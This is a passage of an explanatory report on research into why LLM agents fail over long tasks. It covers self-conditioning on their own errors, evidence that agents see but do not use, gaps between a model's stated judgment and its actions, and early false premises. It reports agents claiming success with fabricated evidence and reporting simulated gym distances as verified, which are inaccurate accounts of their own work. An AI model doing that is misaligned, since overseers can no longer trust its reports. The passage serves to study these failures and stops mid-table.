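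The effect is smaller across a wider range of tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, repeating the word to match the length of each original reply produced almost the same gain as using it once (0.068, compared with 0.069), so the improvement did not come from shortening the context.

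Removing a model's replies deletes its useful work along with its mistakes, so an average this small can hide larger effects in both directions. Li and colleagues therefore chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements may be luck, since there were about six replies to try in each conversation.

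These results suggest that a model's own words are only part of the reason it gets lost. Combining details from many messages may also be difficult in itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often responded about as well without their earlier replies as with them.

### Errors that lead to new errors

An agent's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

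If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of a perfect run drops to one half after about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, this takes about 693 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were still perfect by turn 15. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

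There were two likely causes. The context was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Let A(t, e) be the accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The loss by turn 100 then splits into two parts:

A(1) − A(100, e) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, e)]

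The first bracket is the effect of a long context without errors. The second is self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its own earlier errors are in its context. The measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake is not counted again in later turns.

Long contexts and earlier errors both reduced accuracy, but the two effects changed differently with model size. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so the long context did them little harm. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

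Earlier errors had little effect on models trained to reason before answering. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Their training may have taught them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have handled each turn independently, because the context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. If so, earlier errors may affect an agent more when its scaffold keeps old reasoning in the context. Prompting models not trained to reason to work step by step did not remove the effect.

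This seems to conflict with the piecemeal conversations, where reasoning models did no better than others, but the tasks differ. In the running sum, everything the model needs is in the list and the user's messages, so it can ignore its earlier mistakes. In the piecemeal conversations, it has to work out which details came from the user and which it made up. Laban and Hayashi found that the reasoning models wrote replies about 33% longer than the others, and they suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model can then confuse with the user's requirements.

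Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that such cases made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough, and an agent may also repeat a failed action because it has not found an alternative.

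### A wrong number that stays

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model keeps an old mistake, which is a separate problem from making new ones. The test used a small model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and had to number each record as it went. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps.

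Serval then changed one number in the model's earlier output, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. It could have counted the messages, but its instructions were to carry the count forward, so the behaviour isn't unreasonable. When a reminder of the true count appeared before every later message, the model returned to the correct number within two steps in all 20 runs.

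Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record also caused counting errors in all 20 runs of 400 steps. So did adding a list of codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help with another part of the task. Agents face similar conditions, since long tool results often come between their statements.

In shorter runs with the irrelevant text, Serval tested several kinds of reminder. The model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs with no reminder and in 19 with neutral filler of the same length, but in none when the true count preceded every message. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the model received one, it never returned to the right count in 5 and recovered only temporarily in 4 others. This is a trivial task and an undemanding test of one small model, but it shows how a history of wrong statements can outweigh a correct one.

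### Measuring when an agent has settled

If early assumptions steer a run, it would help to detect when an agent has settled on one. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of this inside the model. They gave an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions that it had to research with search tools, and ran each question ten times with some randomness in its choices. At every step they recorded the model's hidden state h, its list of internal numbers at a given layer. For the n runs of a question with usable states, they averaged the similarity of every pair:

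similarity = average over all pairs i, j of (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers call high similarity "representational commitment", which is a narrower idea than commitment to a premise. High similarity indicates that separate runs have reached similar states, but it does not show that any one run has stopped responding to evidence.

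They compared this similarity with how much the runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by its mean. Across the 94 questions with enough data, runs tended to vary less in length when their hidden states were more alike at step 4. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for only about 12% of the differences in variability between questions (0.35²). The relationship was stronger on easy questions (−0.57) and absent on hard ones (−0.02). Two other models also showed a negative correlation, as did Llama on a second set of questions.

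Much of the correlation arises because runs that find the same documents have similar text in their contexts, so they tend to have similar hidden states and to behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the link with hidden states disappeared. An agent may settle early because it has already found good evidence, which is not a fault.

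The measure also does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on 21 questions it nearly always got wrong, mostly with the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant. Runs on the second group did vary more in length, so behaviour may give a weak sign of error that the hidden states do not.

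Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. The agent got 23 of the 100 questions wrong in all ten runs. Ten runs of one model are not very independent of each other, especially if they read the same pages. When Mehta and Datta told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with neutral filler of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve (90.8%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary agent).

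Early settling can therefore be measured, at least roughly, but the measurement doesn't show whether the agent has settled on a mistake. Checking whether the agent's statements are consistent doesn't show this either. For example, if a model starts from the wrong stock figure and subtracts correctly from it, its later figures will all be wrong but consistent with each other. In a second experiment, Şenol had models keep track of budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. With the full conversation in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, while the logical coherence of the replies fell far less and the similarity between repeated answers rose.

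## Contrary evidence that is noticed but not acted on

The agent wrote "Hi Alex" to Mike Chen even though Mike Chen's name was already in its context. This evidence against its premise did not change what it wrote. Such a failure can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Suppose an agent believes that the payment module is crashing a website, but a log file shows that the login module is at fault. The agent could go wrong in four ways.

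| Failure | What the agent does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Never opens the log | A rule about when to check |
| Misreading | Opens the log but mistakes old entries for new ones | Clearer tool output or a more capable model |
| Noticing and ignoring | Notes the login errors, draws no conclusion and goes on editing the payment module | Having to record what each result changes |
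| Judging correctly but acting otherwise | Writes that the payment module is not at fault, then edits it anyway | A closer link between judgment and action |

Evidence non-uptake means obtaining a result and proceeding without using it. It also happens in teams, when one agent doesn't use another's findings. It can be hard to distinguish from misreading in a trajectory, because an agent that doesn't mention a result may have misunderstood it.

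### Results that agents see but don't use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them, then measured how often agents saw the solutions and how often they used them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. Agents running on three models saw the file in 79–81% of runs but used it in 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the help text listed a command that returns "the complete solution to this task". Agents running on gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

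An agent might leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating, so these figures may overstate how often agents overlook one. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length. On a set of software bugs, agents also used the solution more often when they had only a command line than when they also had a file editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool triggers habits from training, so the agent starts editing before it has examined its environment. The planted files didn't contradict anything the agents had said, so agents can fail to use evidence even when they have no earlier claim to defend.

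*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that agents left unused in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used one of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B) in one of two simple scaffolds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned just over 600 of these runs into graphs. It labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers, and drew arrows between them. An arrow could show that a test addressed a hypothesis, that evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis, or that a new hypothesis replaced an old one. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no arrow connecting it to a test (an untested claim) or a result that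 informs no later step (non-uptake).

| Pattern | Share of traces that contain it |
|---|---|
| The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent obtains evidence and doesn't use it | 68% |
| The agent makes a claim and doesn't test it | 53% |
| Contrary evidence leads the agent to change a belief | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected an answer and then submitted it anyway. It was identifying a molecule from its spectra and had proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated that molecule's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," it wrote. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximate. But the number of hydrogen atoms follows directly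 from the structure, so approximation can't explain the mismatch.

### How much the 68% means

The percentages are easy to misread. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* makes clear that the 68% counts runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. If an agent failed to use one result in 20, at random, a run with 22 results would have a

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68

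chance of containing at least one unused result. A high rate per run is therefore compatible with an agent that uses most of what it finds.

Many runs may never have produced a refutation, so the 26% doesn't mean that agents disregarded three refutations out of four. In the traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5, belief changes after contrary evidence were more common (41%) than contradictions left unresolved (23%). One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, told Science News that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear. The isopropyl run fits that description, but many other runs don't.

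Non-uptake was also most common in routine workflows, where it probably mattered least. It appeared in 82% of traces from these workflows, in which agents often succeeded, and in 60% of traces from tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The labelling rules count every tool result as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved, and an agent can safely ignore many such messages.

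Differences between models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Non-uptake appeared in 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 77% of GPT-4o's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Claude was the strongest of the three and made the most tool calls, so it had more results that it could leave unused. The paper's appendix also gives a conflicting figure of 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o.

Non-uptake is defined by a missing arrow, and the annotating model was instructed to omit any arrow it was unsure about, which would tend to raise the count. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels in a sample of 25 traces, but a reviewer can spot a wrong arrow more easily than a missing one.

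The graphs can also miss corrections that an agent makes without comment. In one published example, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file and, according to the annotation, never revised that belief. But its script later pointed to a file inside the folder, so it had apparently corrected the mistake.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the underlying model and that a better scaffold can't fix them. In their analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds and graphed traces from only one of them, so the graphs can't show whether a different scaffold would change how agents use evidence.

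### Taking the evidence away

A trajectory records what an agent wrote about a result, but not whether its answer depended on that result. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this by altering the data for 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. For each question, one version of the data lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and another supported a different answer. A third version had only harmless changes, such as reordering the cells, which hardly affected the answers.

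One benchmark question was about which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". The benchmark gave the answer full credit.

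The table shows the average results for agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Two GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly.

| Data the agents received | Credit for the original answer | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90 |
| None | 83% | Not reported |
| Evidence withdrawn | 77% | 69 |
| Evidence reversed | 30% | 77 |

The drop in confidence suggests that the agents noticed the evidence was gone. In 35% of the runs with evidence withdrawn, they also stated that the data could not settle the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs.

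Much of this is a reasonable response to a forced choice. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist who had to pick one of four genes would pick it with or without the data. The 77% is slightly lower than the agents' score with no data. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents never chose it with the original data but chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was withdrawn. Credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In the other 43% of runs, the agents still picked an answer even though they could have declined.

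Reversed evidence is a stricter test, because the data then support a definite alternative. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs. Here too, keeping the old answer can be sensible. If background knowledge favours a textbook marker by 99 to 1 and the new data favour another gene by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour the textbook marker by 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that a gene typical of the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells. It concluded that the gene's data "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from general knowledge. This was nearly right, since Zhang and Li had moved the values themselves. Some questions also ask what an earlier study found or used, and editing the study's data doesn't change the answer to those.

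Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data. Agents were also only slightly more likely (67%) to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions.

They then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With reversed data, the agents followed the evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the reversed data, and misreading it explains few of the original failures. What they already knew about the genes often outweighed the data.

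Zhang and Li also calculated how often an agent gave the right answer on the original data, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents did all three in 41% of cases. Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, although it was the least accurate of them on the original data. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

### Knowing the right move and making another

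Simple games make it easier to compare a model's judgment with its action, because researchers know the best move. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had small and medium-sized Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. A good player tries enough buttons to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the button that had given the best rewards so far. Reinforcement learning on the rewards narrowed the gap between the models' reasoning and their choices.

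Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran gpt-oss-20b through 200 games in a small maze. The model saw the whole map at every step. In three examples, it correctly reported in a separate query that a direction was blocked, yet chose that direction in the game. For a more general measure, the researchers estimated from the model's internal numbers where it took itself to be, and from its choices which positions it preferred. They then calculated

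gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

A gap of 0 means the model did what its estimated beliefs and preferences recommend. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

These estimates are rough, though. The estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore be measurement error. The separate reports about blocked directions are more direct evidence, but Okcu and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

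### Forecasts nobody can make

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied the same gap using questions that nobody can reliably answer. The model plays an analyst's assistant, and a client asks whether an asset's price will be higher after a set period, such as 30 days. The model can give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Declining is correct because short-term price movements are close to a coin flip. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment.

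No check could settle these questions in advance, so an answer doesn't rest on what this report calls an unverified premise about the price. The experiment tests the narrower question of whether a model that can recognise a question as unanswerable will act accordingly.

Aggarwal gave twelve models 24 such questions with different panels of market data. He took the numbers in the fabricated panel from other dates for the same asset and made them consistent with each other, so the models could not detect the substitution.

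| What the model saw | Share of decisions to answer |
|---|---|
| A short panel with the price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real data | 37.6% |
| A full panel of fabricated data | 36.8% |

Aggarwal calls the short panel "no panel", although it contains some data. The full panels raised the answer rate by about the same amount whether their numbers were real or not. The models answered more often because the panel was longer, whatever it contained. They weren't failing to tell useful evidence from useless, because real indicators are also almost useless for predicting short-term prices.

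A separate run on 40 questions included a condition with no data. Models answered 6.5% of the time with the bare question, 14.8% with two prices and 54.0% with a full panel. The probabilities they gave hardly moved, with the average distance from 50% going from 4.7 to 7.7 points. When the full panel was for a different asset, they answered only 3.5% of the time, so they were not responding to just any block of numbers. The models could also read the panels. In a related run, 99.9% of their answers were correct on questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value.

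The effect almost disappeared when Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question was knowable. With a full panel, they classed it as unknowable 90% of the time, and the share of questions they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they answered only 0.4% of the questions they had classed as unknowable, so nearly all the remaining answers were to questions they had classed differently. An instruction of similar length to be "thorough and diligent" reduced the answer rate only to 47.6%.

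### What counts as committing

The 54% depends heavily on how Aggarwal defines commitment. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, it falls to 7.5%. Most of the answers were closer to "a 55% chance", which tells the client very little and does little harm. For an event with a true probability of one half, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

A forecast of 57.7% would score about 0.256, barely worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The models scored 0.281 because they tended to predict the wrong direction. The models mostly agreed with each other and relied on recent price trends, so the poor score may be specific to one period in the market.

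The panels mostly affected three of the twelve models, all from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel and 62.5% with the full real one. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0% to 45.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 0% to 12.5%. Of the other nine models, two responded weakly, three answered nearly every time regardless of the panel, and four never answered, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable output. The three Claude models were also inconsistent across sets. On another set, covering cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku 4.5 never answered and Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the time.

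Training can change this behaviour in a small model. Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. When given a full panel, the resulting model answered none of the 40 unpredictable price questions, but it still answered questions that could be answered from the panel. It also answered 95.8% of the questions about the future that it could work out, such as whether an alarm would ring before the hour, so it had not simply learned to refuse questions about the future.

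The improvement depended on the format of the prompt. When the format left no room for reasoning, the fine-tuned models often called for a web search instead of declining, though a search could not show what would happen in the future. Their accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%. In that format, one model from a 516-case variant of the training answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, giving a probability each time.

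### Belief and acceptance in models

These experiments fit the distinction between credence and acceptance, but a gap between the two isn't always a fault. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the agents' stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 when the evidence disappeared, and most of them kept the same answer. An option with a 69% chance of being right is still the best of four, so a lower credence needn't change a forced choice. Lower credence should matter more when agents can decline, and there the remaining 43% of runs look like a failure. The isopropyl run is a clearer failure because the agent rejected a structure in writing and then submitted it.

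Aggarwal's models resemble Bratman's climber in that their decision to act changed more than the odds they stated. But the climber's caution depends on the stakes, and the stakes were the same with the full panel as with the bare question. The models became more likely to act without better evidence or a better reason to act.

The claim that their beliefs did not change is less secure. The prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the average for the bare question may come from far fewer decisions, and from different models, than the average for the full panel. In another run, Aggarwal asked models to rate how much of a predictive edge they had, and by this measure belief and action changed together. The average rating rose from 2.0 with no indicators to 14.1 with seven, while the share of answers rose from 0% to 50%.

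The effect of asking about knowability first also has two possible explanations. Aggarwal's is that the models already had the right judgment but didn't use it when choosing an action. Alternatively, the question may have prompted a judgment that the models would not otherwise have made. Having "unknowable" in the context could then have shaped the next output, as the first answer shifted the second in Armstrong's experiment. The separate reports in Okcu and colleagues' maze favour Aggarwal's explanation, because the model could give the right information but didn't use it when it moved.

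Training may also have shaped a model's stated confidence, its actions and its answers to direct questions differently, so that no single degree of belief underlies all three. Protocols that force an agent to update its beliefs after each result would then achieve little if the agent could record the right update and still act as before.

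## How a wrong premise travels through a run and between agents

The agent that rejected the isopropyl ester and then submitted it made its mistake at the end of the run. In many runs the mistake comes much earlier, and the agent may then work competently for dozens of steps on a task it has already failed. The damage depends largely on how many later steps rely on the mistake.

### Many small errors or one false premise

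Suppose an agent's errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, so its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, where p is its accuracy per step. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose another agent makes no slips at all, but every step relies on a premise that has a probability q of being true. It succeeds with probability q whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. If q is 0.37, the two agents succeed equally often over 100 steps, so a success rate alone can't show which kind of failure an agent is prone to. An agent that is prone to both succeeds with probability

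q · pᵗ

If the first agent could detect a failed step and retry it once, both attempts would fail on only one step in 10,000, and its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 99%. Retries wouldn't help the second agent, which already carries out each step correctly and has to test its premise instead. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.999, an agent succeeds 63% of the time over 100 steps. Removing every slip would raise this to 70%. One early check that exposes a false premise 80% of the time, and lets the agent replace it with a true one, would raise it to 85%.

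| | Independent errors | One false premise |
|---|---|---|
| When the run goes wrong | At any step | When the agent adopts the premise |
| Later steps | Mostly sound and still useful | Sound in themselves but useless |
| Effect of a longer task | Success falls steadily | Little change unless the agent adopts new premises |
| What helps | More accurate steps, retries | Testing the premise before building on it |

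In real runs, agents sometimes recover from errors, but one error can also make the next more likely through self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues use a simple model of recovery in which a run is clean, contaminated or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost for good. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent can make errors fairly often and still do well if it finds and undoes them quickly.

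### Three points in a failed run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the point at which coding agents go wrong. They studied 1,794 runs, 1,184 of which failed, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using seven models in three scaffolds. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then independently read each failed run and settled the labels.

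The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The first was the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure and was not necessarily the first error. It occurred at a median of step 7. The second was the loss of recoverability, after which the agent never got back on course, at a median of about step 12. The third was the first visible sign that something had gone wrong, at a median of about step 16. Half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or more.

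Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the loss of recoverability was one step, although subtracting the medians above would suggest that agents usually have about five steps to recover. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, while in about 20% the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps later. "Could" is used loosely here, because the annotators recorded only that an agent did not recover, and a better agent might have.

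In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, though the pages themselves may have been good. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that there was no repository there. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

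A false premise could explain why decisive errors come early, but so could independent errors. If each step had a constant 8.4% chance of a decisive error, the average decisive error would come at step 12 and the median at step 8, compared with the observed 12 and 7. The decisive error also usually falls in the first part of a failed run, but this is weak evidence because agents that carry on after an error make the rest of the run longer.

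Run length provides a better test, because independent errors should make longer runs fail more often. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs in which longer runs did fail more often, but once the researchers controlled for task difficulty, longer runs failed less often. A fixed risk of error at every step does not easily explain this result. One possible explanation is that some of the extra steps are checks, since the same analysis found that gathering context and validating results distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

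### What the decisive errors were

Zhao and colleagues call an error "epistemic" if the information needed to avoid it was already available but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Of the decisive errors, 57.9% were epistemic, 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment. The epistemic share varied from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

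The most common cause of failure was a false premise, which the annotators defined as acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment. It accounted for 30.7% of decisive errors. The other epistemic errors were neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%), misreading output (4.4%), continuing despite contrary evidence (4.1%) and acting before a basic check (3.7%).

A run with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little evidence such a premise may need. The agent had to create a shared folder, /srv/shared, and set its access rights. It first tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission, although the message meant only that the program was missing.

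Its next command was meant to create the folder and, if that worked, use sudo to add a group of users. The command returned the same message. Since the second part would have run only if the first had succeeded, the message was evidence that the folder now existed. But the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder and eventually built a substitute in its home directory. It then checked the substitute's access rights and found them correct. That check could not have revealed the mistake because it relied on the same premise as the work it was checking.

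In a case like this, it is hard to tell a false premise from a lack of knowledge. The model may not have known how the two parts of the command were connected, or it may have known and not applied the knowledge. The annotators agreed well on the causes overall, but their agreement doesn't establish what a model knew.

### After the point of no recovery

Agents seldom stopped once recovery had become impossible. The table shows what they mainly did in the remaining steps of failed runs.

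| What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but had misdiagnosed the cause. Each repair could be reasonable given that diagnosis, so when one failed, they tried another instead of reconsidering the diagnosis. An agent would behave this way if it were willing to revise its actions but not the premise behind them.

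Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, more than the last row shows, because it often accompanied other behaviour. In 84% of those cases it began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so it was usually a result of the failure rather than its cause.

Agents made errors in successful runs as well as failed ones, and 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one sign before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

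This difference is large, but it doesn't show that responding would have made the other runs succeed. An agent that recovers from an error has almost by definition responded to some sign of it, and the failed runs may have involved harder tasks with less obvious fixes.

An outside observer also has trouble detecting the problem in time. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. It detected 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For runs that began with a false premise, adding the requirements raised detection from 15% to 32%. The model warned before the run became unrecoverable in fewer than 9% of failed runs.

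*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties in 2,518 runs across software engineering, computer use and science. Agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught it themselves. Of six strong models used as judges, even the best identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Whether an agent recovered depended on the task and the feedback from the environment, not on the scaffold.

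Whether an agent notices a problem probably depends heavily on the kind of feedback it gets. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made tools fail on purpose. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. When a result is believable, nothing prompts the agent to question its assumptions.

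### Contrary evidence within the run

An agent is unlikely to notice a mistake if nothing in the run contradicts it, so it matters how often failed runs contain such evidence. In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed the Alex Turner run, looked for it in 95 other failures. Nearly all came from two kinds of agent team answering research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web-browsing agent, a coder and other agents. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of agents with different expertise.

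For each run, researchers identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabricated fact or result. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation.

For 88 of the runs, people had previously marked the step they considered decisive. In 37 of these, the fault began earlier, by a median of three steps. Usually a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it.

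In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure appeared. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In most of these (41 runs), the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued as before. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

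A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, and agents sometimes made a new plan or tried again, but no response fully removed the wrong information from their working state. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the problem, so the same loop returned in a slightly different form.

These figures come only from failed runs. If an agent finds contrary evidence and corrects its mistake, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. Wang and colleagues would therefore have found few successful corrections even if agents made them often. Their results describe how failures unfold, but can't show what share of contrary evidence agents ignore in general.

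The annotator was also a model, a separate copy of Claude that read each run and filled in the record. It rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 cases. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured whether people would agree with its annotations. Its labels were within one step of the human labels in 59% of cases, which offers some reassurance.

Some failures had another cause, which the labels partly hide. A text search of the full collection showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of them, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. About 16 of the 95 annotated runs ended this way. These runs may also have contained an early mistake, but the agents could not correct it after the crash.

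Zhao and colleagues classified what caused the decisive error, and attributed only 4.1% of these errors to ignoring contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues counted any contrary evidence that appeared before the failure showed, so the two findings do not contradict each other. In 32 of the 68 runs where Wang and colleagues found such evidence, it was already there when the fault entered, and in the other 36 it appeared only afterwards. An agent may thus adopt a premise without any evidence against it and meet that evidence only after building on the premise.

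### Which controls could have reached the fault

Wang and colleagues also had the annotating model judge which safeguards would have detected each fault and could have acted on it. The model could mark several safeguards as suitable for a run but only one as the most direct.

| Control | What it does | Would have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
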